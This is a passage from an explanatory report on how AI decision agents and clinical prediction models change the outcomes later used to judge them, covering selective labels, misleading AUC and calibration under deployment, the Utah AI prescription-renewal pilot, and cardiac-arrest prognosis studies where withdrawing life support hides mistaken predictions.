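# When an AI agent's decisions change the outcomes used to judge it

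## How a decision can change the outcome that later judges it

A decision agent is an AI system that chooses an action for a case, or whose recommendation people normally follow. Judging one by how its cases turned out works badly when its decisions helped to produce those outcomes. Suppose an agent that rations intensive care turns a patient down because she seems unlikely to survive, and she dies without it. A lending agent charges a borrower more because it rates him a bad risk, and he defaults on the larger payments. An agent that picks research projects gives one money and staff because it expects the project to succeed, and it does. All three forecasts look right afterwards, but the decisions based on them may have helped to make them come true.

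Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction or decision on the outcome it concerns. When people or systems act on a prediction, they can make the predicted outcome more likely (a self-fulfilling prediction) or less likely (a self-defeating prediction). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, gives hospital examples of both. If a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts a high risk that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra care, and the patient stays at home. The second prediction then looks wrong, although the warning may have been sound and useful.

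### Two potential outcomes and one record

Statisticians describe the difficulty with potential outcomes: the results a case would have under each available action, of which anyone ever sees only one. With two actions, write A = 1 for stepping in and A = 0 for leaving the case alone. Y(1) is then the outcome if someone steps in, and Y(0) the outcome if nobody does. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, apply this notation to hospital readmission. A = 1 means that the clinician books a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge, A = 0 means no additional follow-up, and Y(a) = 1 means that under action a the patient has an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The hospital's records contain a single value:

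Y = Y(A) = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

The other potential outcome stays unknown, however long the hospital waits.

In the intensive care case, let A = 1 stand for admission and Y = 1 for death. Some patients would die whether or not they were admitted, and some would survive either way. Others would survive only if admitted, and a few might die only because of the treatment. When a refused patient dies, intensive care might have saved them, or they might have died there too. Suppose an agent refuses 100 patients and 80 of them die. The hospital's records would be the same whether intensive care would have saved none of the 80 or 40 of them. If it would have saved none, the agent freed the beds without causing any deaths. If it would have saved 40, the refusals caused 40 deaths.

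### Three questions that people put to one outcome

Much of the confusion comes from treating "was the agent right?" as one question. It can mean at least three things:

- Was the forecast right about a case that nobody treats? The answer depends on Y(0).
- Was the forecast right given the action that the agent took? The answer depends on Y(A).
- Did the action beat the alternative? The answer depends on both Y(1) and Y(0).

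The record of each case shows only what happened under the action taken. The refused patient died without intensive care, so a forecast that she would die without it came true. But she was presumably refused because she was expected to die even with intensive care, and nobody observed Y(1), her outcome with it. The lender did observe Y(1), what the borrower did at the higher rate, but the forecast that raised the rate concerned his risk at the ordinary one. The funder of the research project also knows Y(1), but has no record of what the researchers would have achieved without the grant.

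This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and the borrower might have defaulted at any interest rate. But the record of forecasts and outcomes can look the same whether the forecaster only predicted the defaults or helped cause them.

### Four problems that look alike

An agent's decision can change the outcome, hide it, change which cases arrive, or change how someone measures the result. People often call all of this feedback, along with related problems that need different fixes.

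Hidden outcomes are known as selective labels when they can be observed only for cases that received a certain decision, such as repayment for approved loans. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, with bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a defendant is jailed until trial, nobody can find out whether he would have failed to appear in court or committed another crime if released, the events that risk tools for judges aim to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only in cases that staff chose to investigate.

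Changed outcomes are probably easier to overlook than hidden ones. If a lender refuses a loan, the data has a visible gap where the repayment history would be. But a loan made at a raised rate has a complete repayment history that looks like any other, so an analyst may have no reason to suspect that the rate affected it.

Decisions can also change the mix of cases. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a triage system may change when and where patients arrive without changing the medical link between symptoms and illness. Feng and colleagues note that patients may join or leave a hospital system because of how well its algorithm performs, and that clinicians may consult the algorithm only on difficult cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending, where applicants may change their payment patterns once they know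 that a model is monitoring them. An agent's average results can then rise or fall even though it handles each kind of case as well as before.

Finally, a decision can affect how the outcome is measured. Hospitals may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient who earlier received a high readmission score, an example Feng and colleagues list under "circular definitions". Readmission, the outcome used to judge the score, then depends partly on a decision by people who have seen the score. In 1983, Begg and Greenes described a related problem called verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy after a positive diagnostic test but often not after a negative one. Definitive diagnoses therefore exist mainly for patients who tested positive, which biases the test's measured accuracy.

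*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, treats verification bias and selective labels as closely related. The two are hard to separate because both leave labels missing, but the two examples differ in practice. A tumour is present or absent whether or not anyone takes a biopsy, so more biopsies would supply the missing labels. A defendant in jail has no court date to miss, so further checking of his file can't show whether he would have missed one. Likewise, once an agent has acted, no further checking can reveal Y(0), the outcome if it had not acted.

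A lender's decisions can change the outcomes in its loan book in several ways at once. The lender refuses some applicants and charges others more, careful borrowers go to a competitor, and staff watch the accounts labeled risky so closely that they declare defaults sooner.

### What the usual scores compare

Most evaluations of a forecasting system report a few standard scores. The table defines them, with invented numbers for the readmission example. It also defines propensity, which describes the decisions rather than the forecasts.

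| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | How well scores rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.8, a patient who returns has a higher score than one who does not in 80 of 100 random pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 return |
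| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that have the outcome | 60 of 100 flagged patients return |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged cases that do not have the outcome | 90 of 100 unflagged patients stay out |
| Propensity | The probability that a case of a given kind receives a given action | 70 of 100 elderly patients with heart failure get a follow-up |

Except for propensity, each entry compares a forecast with an outcome, and the outcome in the file is Y(A). That is the wrong column for evaluating how well the system predicts untreated risk. Dropping the treated patients and computing the scores on the rest doesn't fix the problem. Feng and colleagues explain that if clinicians treat mainly the patients with high predicted risk, the untreated patients are the lower-risk ones.

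Suppose a system flags 100 patients. Without a follow-up, 50 of them have an 80% chance of readmission and the other 50 have a 40% chance. If nobody received a follow-up, 60 would return, so the true positive predictive value is 60%. Clinicians then book follow-ups for 40 of the riskier patients and 10 of the others. Of the 50 patients left without one, 10 have the 80% risk and 40 have the 40% risk, so about 24 return. An evaluator who counts only these 50 patients gets a predictive value of 48% and concludes that the system raises too many false alarms. Among unflagged patients, the same selection makes the negative predictive value look too high. Feng and colleagues note that AUC and accuracy are also distorted unless the analyst adjusts for the propensities, meaning each patient's probability of receiving a follow-up. That adjustment requires overlap, which means that every kind of case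 has some chance of receiving each action under comparison.

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always achieve this, however strongly the forecasts influence the outcomes. The paper also shows that calibration may be of little use, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can explain none of the variation between cases. Suppose an agent gives everybody a 50% risk, and the care that follows from that score leaves everybody with exactly that risk. An observer who saw only the data might conclude that the agent was a very good forecaster and had no influence on the outcomes.

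### A problem older than machine learning

Economists encountered this problem first. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make reliable economic forecasting possible. As the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning, any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would alter the outcome being forecast.

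The effect's popular name comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), in which the sociologist Robert Merton describes a sound bank that fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton requires the prophecy to be false at the outset. Current usage is broader, and covers a lender's forecast of default that may be partly right before the higher interest rate it leads to makes default more likely. Merton also described how the outcome can mislead an evaluator: "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". In a footnote he named the opposite case, a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment, the "suicidal prophecy".

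Merton wrote mainly about racial prejudice, and one of his examples included something like a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers had few other jobs open to them and did become strikebreakers. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. Because these unions had reversed the original decision, he could compare its outcome with that of the alternative. This was not a controlled experiment, since those industries may have differed in other ways.

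In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, responded to Morgenstern's pessimism by asking whether a public prediction could come true despite its own influence. If R(p) is the outcome after someone publishes the prediction p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, then the prediction is correct when R(p) = p. If R is continuous, at least one such value must exist, because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where R(p) = p. For example, if voters like to back a winner and R(p) = 0.35 + 0.3p, a candidate whose published poll gives her 35% will get 45.5% of the vote, and the poll will look wrong. If the poll gives her 50%, she will get exactly 50%.

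However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Even when a prediction is correct, that doesn't show the outcome was good.

Machine learning took up this problem late because its standard theory assumes that the world does not react to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) drops that assumption and lets the distribution of data depend on the model. In its opening example, a bank's high interest rate raises the borrower's risk of default. Here the influence comes from many separate predictions, each affecting the person it is about, rather than from one public forecast about a whole economy.

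### When the agent acts by itself

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome because nobody hears them. A decision agent's forecast can affect the outcome even if nobody reads it, because the agent acts on it.

An agent that acts by a fixed rule also removes a source of evidence. A doctor who reads a risk score sometimes ignores it, so similar patients get different treatments that an evaluator can compare, however imperfectly. The agent takes the same action in every case with the same data. The probability of each action given the data (its propensity) is then 0 or 1, so there is no overlap, meaning no cases with the same data but different actions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a version of this for predictions. If the facts of the case fully determine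 the prediction, the data cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of those facts. The paper identifies exceptions, the plainest of which is randomness in the predictions. Software has an advantage over a doctor in that it can log every prediction and the probability of every action, if its owners decide in advance to keep them.

AI is moving from advice to action in a Utah pilot, where the company Doctronic has run a system since January 2026 that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls it an "autonomous AI agent" and counts 192 eligible drugs. Under the pilot's design, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal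 is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

The early evidence mostly measures how often physicians agreed with the AI's choices, which doesn't show what happened to the patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in five months of data, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Later figures from the Utah broadcaster KUER, relayed by Nonalgorithmic, cover 2,317 requests up to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that outside clinicians reviewed, they flagged 13 for safety concerns.

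The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists refill timeliness, adherence and safety outcomes among the things the pilot tracks. If a system renews a prescription within minutes, the renewal itself produces a timely refill. Safety is harder to judge. Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, and that may be true. But a renewal through a doctor often includes questions, and sometimes a blood test, that would reveal a problem, and a patient who skips the visit misses that chance to have one recorded.

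## Why accuracy can rise while results get worse

Hospitals often supervise a prediction model by checking that its predictions stay accurate, but this check can mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC improves or help them while its AUC declines. According to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance.

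### More deaths and a better score

In the paper's main hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the centre now refuses it to the patients it would help while still giving it to patients who gain nothing from it.

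In an invented example, the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones. If it treats everyone, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive. If it treats only the slow group, 70% of that group still survive, but survival in the fast group falls to 20%.

With only two possible scores, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher score, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had the lower score.

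| | Treat everyone | Treat slow tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 350 | 350 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 250 | 100 |
| All survivors | 600 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 350/600 = 0.583 | 350/450 = 0.778 |
| Specificity | 250/400 = 0.625 | 400/550 = 0.727 |
| AUC | 0.604 | 0.753 |

The new policy causes 150 extra deaths, but an evaluator who looked only at AUC would conclude that the model had improved with use. Even if 40% of the untreated fast group survived, the policy would still cause 50 extra deaths, and AUC would still rise, to about 0.65.

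Doctors do sometimes ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, gives a more everyday example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital doesn't have enough intensive rehabilitation for everyone who has a knee replaced, so it reserves the therapy mainly for patients predicted to recover best. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement. They recover slowly, as predicted, and the hospital takes this accuracy as evidence that the tool works.

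### When a model is self-fulfilling and when it is harmful

In the simplified formal setting, each patient has one yes-or-no feature x (such as a fast-growing tumour), one treatment that doctors give or withhold, and one yes-or-no outcome Y. The model f uses x to predict the probability that Y = 1. This outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. The new policy treats a patient only if f(x) is above a threshold λ. Before the model, doctors followed a baseline policy of treating either everyone or no one.

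The paper then defines two properties:

- A model and its threshold are **self-fulfilling** if AUC after deployment is at least as high as AUC before it.
- A model is **harmful** to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the baseline policy.

"Self-fulfilling" is a technical term here that describes how well the model ranks all the patients, not whether a prediction made its own outcome more likely. A model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling because its AUC stays the same.

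The model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the chance of Y = 1 in either group, but not if treatment lowers that chance in both. The policy always treats only the group with the higher predicted chance, so a treatment that raises the chance moves the two groups' outcome rates further apart. This makes the groups easier to tell apart and raises AUC. A treatment that lowers the chance moves the rates closer together, or even makes them cross, and AUC falls.

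A model is harmful if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping a group of patients, or to start one that hurts them. Because this condition doesn't include accuracy, neither a high AUC on historical data nor a successful validation in another hospital guarantees that using the model will help patients.

### Fewer heart attacks and a worse score

In the opposite case, which van Amsterdam and colleagues call "beneficial self-defeating", patients do better and AUC falls. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 untreated patients, half at high risk of a heart attack and half at low risk. Heart attacks occur in 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group. The hospital then starts giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and their rate drops to 15%.

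The drug cuts heart attacks from 250 to 125. Before the drug, 200 of the 250 patients who had a heart attack came from the high-risk group, and 450 of the 750 who had none came from the low-risk group, so AUC was (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. With the drug, those shares become 75 of 125 and 450 of 875, and AUC falls to about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A more effective drug would lower AUC further. If it cut the high-risk group's heart attack rate to 5%, only 75 patients would have a heart attack, and AUC would be about 0.41. The model would then rank patients worse than chance, because the patients it flagged as high-risk would be less likely to have a heart attack than the others.

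A hospital that requires a minimum AUC might withdraw this model, and the heart attacks would return. Fybish and Susnjak note that when a predicted outcome doesn't happen, the public may believe the model was wrong and trust later predictions less.

### What a change in AUC can reveal

In this small setting, three facts are enough for an evaluator to work out whether a model did harm: the baseline policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether AUC rose or fell. The table rearranges the paper's eight cases.

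| Predicted outcome and new policy | Baseline policy | If AUC rose | If AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

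The table's conclusions hold because the new policy changes care for exactly one group. In the tumour case (first row), patients with slow tumours get the same treatment as before, so their survival stays the same. If AUC rises, the patients with fast tumours must be doing worse. In the heart attack case (last row), only the high-risk group's care changes, so a fall in AUC means these patients are having fewer heart attacks.

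AUC helps here only by showing whether the treatment works for the group whose care changed. Someone who already knows that the treatment helps both groups can tell that withdrawing it did harm and adding it did good, whether AUC rose or fell.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check whether a hospital may have done harm after it has deployed a model without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

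### The numerical experiment

To find out whether harmful self-fulfilling models need extreme treatment effects, the researchers calculated AUC and outcomes before and after deployment for a large grid of artificial settings. They used no patient data. The chance of the outcome in each setting came from a standard logistic formula:

log-odds of Y = β₀ + βₓ·x + βₜ·t + βₓₜ·x·t

Here t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and the last term lets the treatment's effect differ between patients with and without the feature. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In the grid, the feature multiplied the odds by between 1.1 and 2.5, while the treatment and the last term each multiplied them by between 0.4 and 2.5. An untreated patient without the feature had a 38% chance of the outcome, and multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises that to 60%.

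Van Amsterdam and colleagues also varied the share of patients with the feature, the baseline policy, and whether the outcome was good or bad. This gave 4,840 combinations, from which they removed those where the feature made no difference to historical risk. According to an appendix to their preprint, AUC held steady or rose in all 1,560 settings where treatment raised the chance of the outcome in both groups, and fell in all 1,508 where treatment lowered it in both. Their theorem does not cover the 764 settings where treatment raised the chance in one group and lowered it in the other. AUC held steady or rose in 244 of these and fell in 520.

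They then kept only the treatments that help on average, since regulators would rarely approve any others. Some models were still harmful even though their AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. Moderate treatment effects were enough to produce this result, and the effects didn't have to differ much between the two groups. The experiment can't show how often hospitals meet such cases, because the researchers chose the settings.

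### What it means when calibration survives

Calibration does better than AUC in the tumour example. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 20% survived after deployment, so a calibration check would have revealed a change. But the same check counts against the useful heart attack model, which predicted a 40% risk for a group in which 15% had a heart attack.

The paper's calibration theorem explains both results. If a model was calibrated on the historical data, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. To see why, write μ₀(x) for the share of group x that had the outcome under the baseline policy and μ_f(x) for the share under the new one. Write π₀(x) and π_f(x) for the group's probability of treatment under each policy. Then

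μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] · [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)]

The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the effect of treatment. For fast tumours, the equation gives (0 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.3, a fall of 30 percentage points. If a model is calibrated both before deployment, so that f(x) = μ₀(x), and afterwards, so that f(x) = μ_f(x), the left side is zero. At least one of the brackets must then be zero too, which means that either the model didn't change the treatment or the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

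This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that a forecaster can always be calibrated despite its own influence, because Perdomo's forecaster needs to match only the outcomes that follow its forecasts. This theorem concerns a fixed model that also matched the old outcomes. Retraining the tumour model on the new records would restore its calibration at 20% survival but leave the harmful policy in place.

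In the abstract, van Amsterdam and colleagues call models that stay calibrated "useless for decision-making", but in the published paper's highlights they write that such models "may be useless". The cautious wording is better, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had instead treated fast tumours and spared the slow group a therapy that did nothing for them. All 600 patients would still survive, and AUC and calibration would not change. Yet 500 people would avoid the side effects, which was the purpose of the change.

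The proof also holds only if the model gives the groups different scores. For example, a model might give 200 patients the same 30% risk of death, and the new policy might prevent ten deaths in one half and cause ten in the other. There would be 60 deaths before and after, so the model would still be calibrated, even though the policy changed whether 20 patients lived or died.

A loss of calibration does not prove that the model changed anything. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. Their discrimination stayed stable while their calibration got worse, and the review attributes this to changes in how common the condition was and in how the predictors related to it.

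### How far the results reach

The paper's broadest conclusion is that a model can have a good AUC after deployment and still be unsafe. This hardly depends on the paper's assumptions, because one counterexample is enough to prove it, and the tumour example is one. Withdrawing an effective treatment from a group also harms that group however many features the model uses.

The table is much more fragile because it assumes that all patients were treated the same way before the model was deployed. According to *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, an article on causal errors in the use of prediction models, most models are built from data in which some patients had already received the treatment in question. Deployment can then change the care of both groups at once.

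Suppose doctors had been treating half of each group at random, with 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients, and the new policy treats all of the high-risk group and none of the low-risk group. Consider two treatments, both of which help everyone:

- One cuts the event rate from 40% to 20% in the high-risk group and from 10% to 5% in the low-risk group. Under the new policy, total events fall from 375 to 300, and AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.60.
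- The other cuts the rate from 40% to 38% in the high-risk group and from 20% to 10% in the low-risk group. Total events rise from 540 to 580, and AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.61.

AUC falls in both cases, but the first policy prevents 75 events and the second causes 40. Even the first policy harms the low-risk patients, who have 25 more events than before. In the paper's setting, harm to one group always means harm on average, because the other group's care stays the same. Here both groups' care changes, so a policy can harm one group and still reduce the total number of events.

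The table also works only if the mix of patients stays the same. In the heart attack example, if high-risk patients went from half of the hospital's intake to a fifth, AUC would fall from 0.70 to about 0.68 even though nobody's care or risk had changed. An evaluator using the table would conclude that the model had helped. The problem gets worse with many features or a continuous score, because AUC then averages over many kinds of patients, and the group whose care changed may be a small part of the total. The researchers leave these extensions to future work.

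The threshold rule is probably the least troublesome assumption for a decision agent, since an agent acting by itself may follow exactly such a rule. Unlike the table, the calibration theorem doesn't depend on the uniform baseline policy, but it still requires the mix of patients and the outcomes each treatment would produce to stay the same.

Diagnosis is a partial exception because a diagnostic prediction usually doesn't change the condition itself. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre in April 2025 that the problems described in the paper were less acute for diagnostic tools as the NHS used them. He added that NHS hospitals did not yet use outcome-prediction models widely.

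In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) assume that the prediction does not affect the true label, and say that diagnostic tasks may meet this condition. Their simulations instead use judges' bail decisions, where the label is whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released without bail. They also assume that correct predictions cause no harm, which trial data can refute. An evaluator takes the patients for whom one tested model was right and another was wrong, and checks whether those assigned to the model that was wrong did better. If they did, the assumption is false, though passing the test doesn't prove it true. The assumption needs testing when a model predicts prognosis. In the tumour example, the model was right that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but the centre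 did harm by acting on that prediction.

### Why comparing outcomes before and after is only a partial remedy

An alternative is to ignore accuracy and count outcomes, which gives the right answer in both worked examples: survivors fall from 600 to 450, and heart attacks fall from 250 to 125. Van Amsterdam and colleagues agree that hospitals may sometimes need to monitor outcomes and treatment decisions, including outcomes in important subgroups chosen in advance. Subgroups matter because the total can improve while one group does worse, as happened with the low-risk patients.

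But other things change between the two periods. In the milder version of the tumour case, 40% of the untreated fast group survive and the total falls from 600 to 550. If a new drug arrives in the same year and raises survival by six percentage points in both groups, the centre will count 610 survivors, ten more than before. With the drug, it would have had 660 if it had kept treating everyone. A general trend in outcomes can hide harm in the same way, and it can also make a good policy look harmful. Checking calibration has the same problem. If the model was calibrated at the start, the calibration gap in each group compares the old outcome rate, stored in the model, with the new one.

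Some owners launch an agent together with a new service, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. A randomised trial avoids both problems by comparing caregivers who have the model with caregivers who don't over the same period, and the paper calls this the best experiment for showing that deployment is safe. *The enemies of reliable and useful clinical prediction models* (2026), a review of the field, also calls for fewer but better models and more resources for assessing their impact. However, developers may update a model many times after its trial, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new trial for every update is typically infeasible.

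## Triage and treatment decisions that change prognosis

The tumour and heart attack examples above were invented, but doctors have studied a real version of the problem for years in patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. These studies show what happens to the evidence when a hospital acts on a forecast of death, and that effect is the same whether a clinician or an AI agent made the forecast. The forecasts in the studies came from clinicians, so the studies can't show how often an agent would be wrong.

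When the heart stops, the brain gets no oxygen, and many resuscitated patients don't wake up. Over the next few days, doctors test their reflexes, record the brain's electrical activity with an EEG and look for other signs of damage. If the results suggest that a patient will never recover to a life they would find acceptable, the doctors and the family may agree to withdraw life support. Withdrawal is the main cause of death in this group after the first 24 hours, according to *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021).

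### How the mistake disappears

Mertens and colleagues describe how a wrong prognosis can end up looking like a correct one:

1. A test suggests severe brain damage, and doctors predict a poor outcome.
2. Because of that prediction, they withdraw life support.
3. The patient dies.
4. The hospital records a poor outcome, as predicted.
5. Researchers who later check the test count this patient as one it got right.

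A patient who would have recovered goes through the same five steps as one who would not. Mertens and colleagues call the prediction "transformative" if it changed the outcome and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway. They argue that researchers can't learn from the correct predictions either, because nobody can tell the two kinds apart after the patient dies. If 100 patients die after a poor prognosis and withdrawal of treatment, their deaths are no evidence that any of the prognoses was right.

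The effect is easiest to see in patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose life support was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. Of the 83 patients with usable reflex results from the first week, 24 had no pupil or corneal reflexes. A year later, 19 of those 24 were dead or seriously disabled, but five had a good outcome. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 24, all of them would presumably have died, and missing reflexes would have looked like a perfect predictor of a poor outcome, even though five of the patients could have had a good one.

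Mistaken optimism is much easier to notice than mistaken pessimism. If doctors expect a recovery and continue treatment but the patient never wakes, the staff and the family can see the mistake. Mertens and colleagues warn that clinicians who regularly see mistaken optimism, and never mistaken pessimism, may gradually make more pessimistic predictions. They do not measure this effect.

Errors in an old test can also distort the evaluation of a new one. One established test checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that it wrongly predicts a poor outcome in 7.7% of patients who would do well. Suppose 100 patients would recover with continued care. The old test flags about eight of them, doctors withdraw life support, and the eight die. If researchers are evaluating a better test that correctly predicted recovery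 for those eight, they will count eight errors against it, and they would have scored it higher if it had repeated the old test's mistakes.

Hiding the new test's results from the treating doctors stops those results from influencing care, but it doesn't remove the errors from the old test. Even this precaution seems to be rare. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported it.

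### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to fill in the missing outcomes by asking specialists. They used a single-centre registry in Pittsburgh of 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, with 246 brain-dead and 94 still unresponsive when they left hospital.

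The remaining 1,431 patients died, and it is uncertain what would have happened to them with full treatment. In 867 cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, although the paper's summary describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal of life support. Elmer and colleagues included these 564 because their doctors may have held back aggressive treatment, such as mechanical support for the heart or kidneys.

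The researchers recruited 38 international experts in care and prognosis after cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four met by video to review each case. They saw the original brain scans and EEGs and could ask for more information from the patient's records. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued. This produced 4,381 estimates, or about three per patient.

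| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this or more | All experts gave this or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

Elmer and colleagues used 1% as their main threshold because medical stakeholders in an earlier international survey had identified it as clinically relevant. If each of the 913 patients above that threshold had exactly a 1% chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered, so 913 is not an estimate of how many would have lived. The median estimate across all the reviews was below 1%.

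The figure of 913 also depends on how many experts reviewed each case. Suppose each expert independently had a 30% chance of giving an estimate of 1% or more. With one reviewer, 30% of patients would receive an estimate that high, but with three reviewers, 66% would receive at least one. Adding reviewers can't raise the count of 227 unanimous cases, because it can only make unanimity harder to reach.

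Expert opinion is a weak substitute for the outcome that nobody observed. The experts knew that these patients had died and how, and the researchers acknowledge that experts get no feedback on this kind of estimate in their work. A specialist who has watched many patients die after treatment was withdrawn may have become pessimistic because of those deaths, even though they don't show what would have happened if treatment had continued. Experts at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did, either because they shared its habits or because they knew its patients better. The answer scale may have raised the experts' estimates, since five of its seven options were above 1% and, as the researchers note, some experts may have felt they should use the whole range.

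To check the experts' estimates, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no estimate was below the 25% to 50% band. So the experts could recognise patients with good prospects, but that is easier than telling a 0.5% chance from a 3% one. As a second check, experts saw 34 cases again at least a year later. They usually gave the same answer, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

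Without assumptions about how the 1,431 patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have fared, the range of possible results is too wide to use. With full treatment, 26% of the whole group would have had a good outcome if all of these patients had done badly, and 86% if all had recovered. The study also does not show that the withdrawals were wrong. A family may reasonably choose to stop treatment when recovery is possible but unlikely, especially if the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability.

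### Comparing places with and without withdrawal

Doctors in South Korea and in some communities in Italy rarely withdraw life support, so their patients can show what happens when treatment continues. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at least partly because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The researchers then looked for similar patients in a Korean registry and an Italian study who had not had life support withdrawn.

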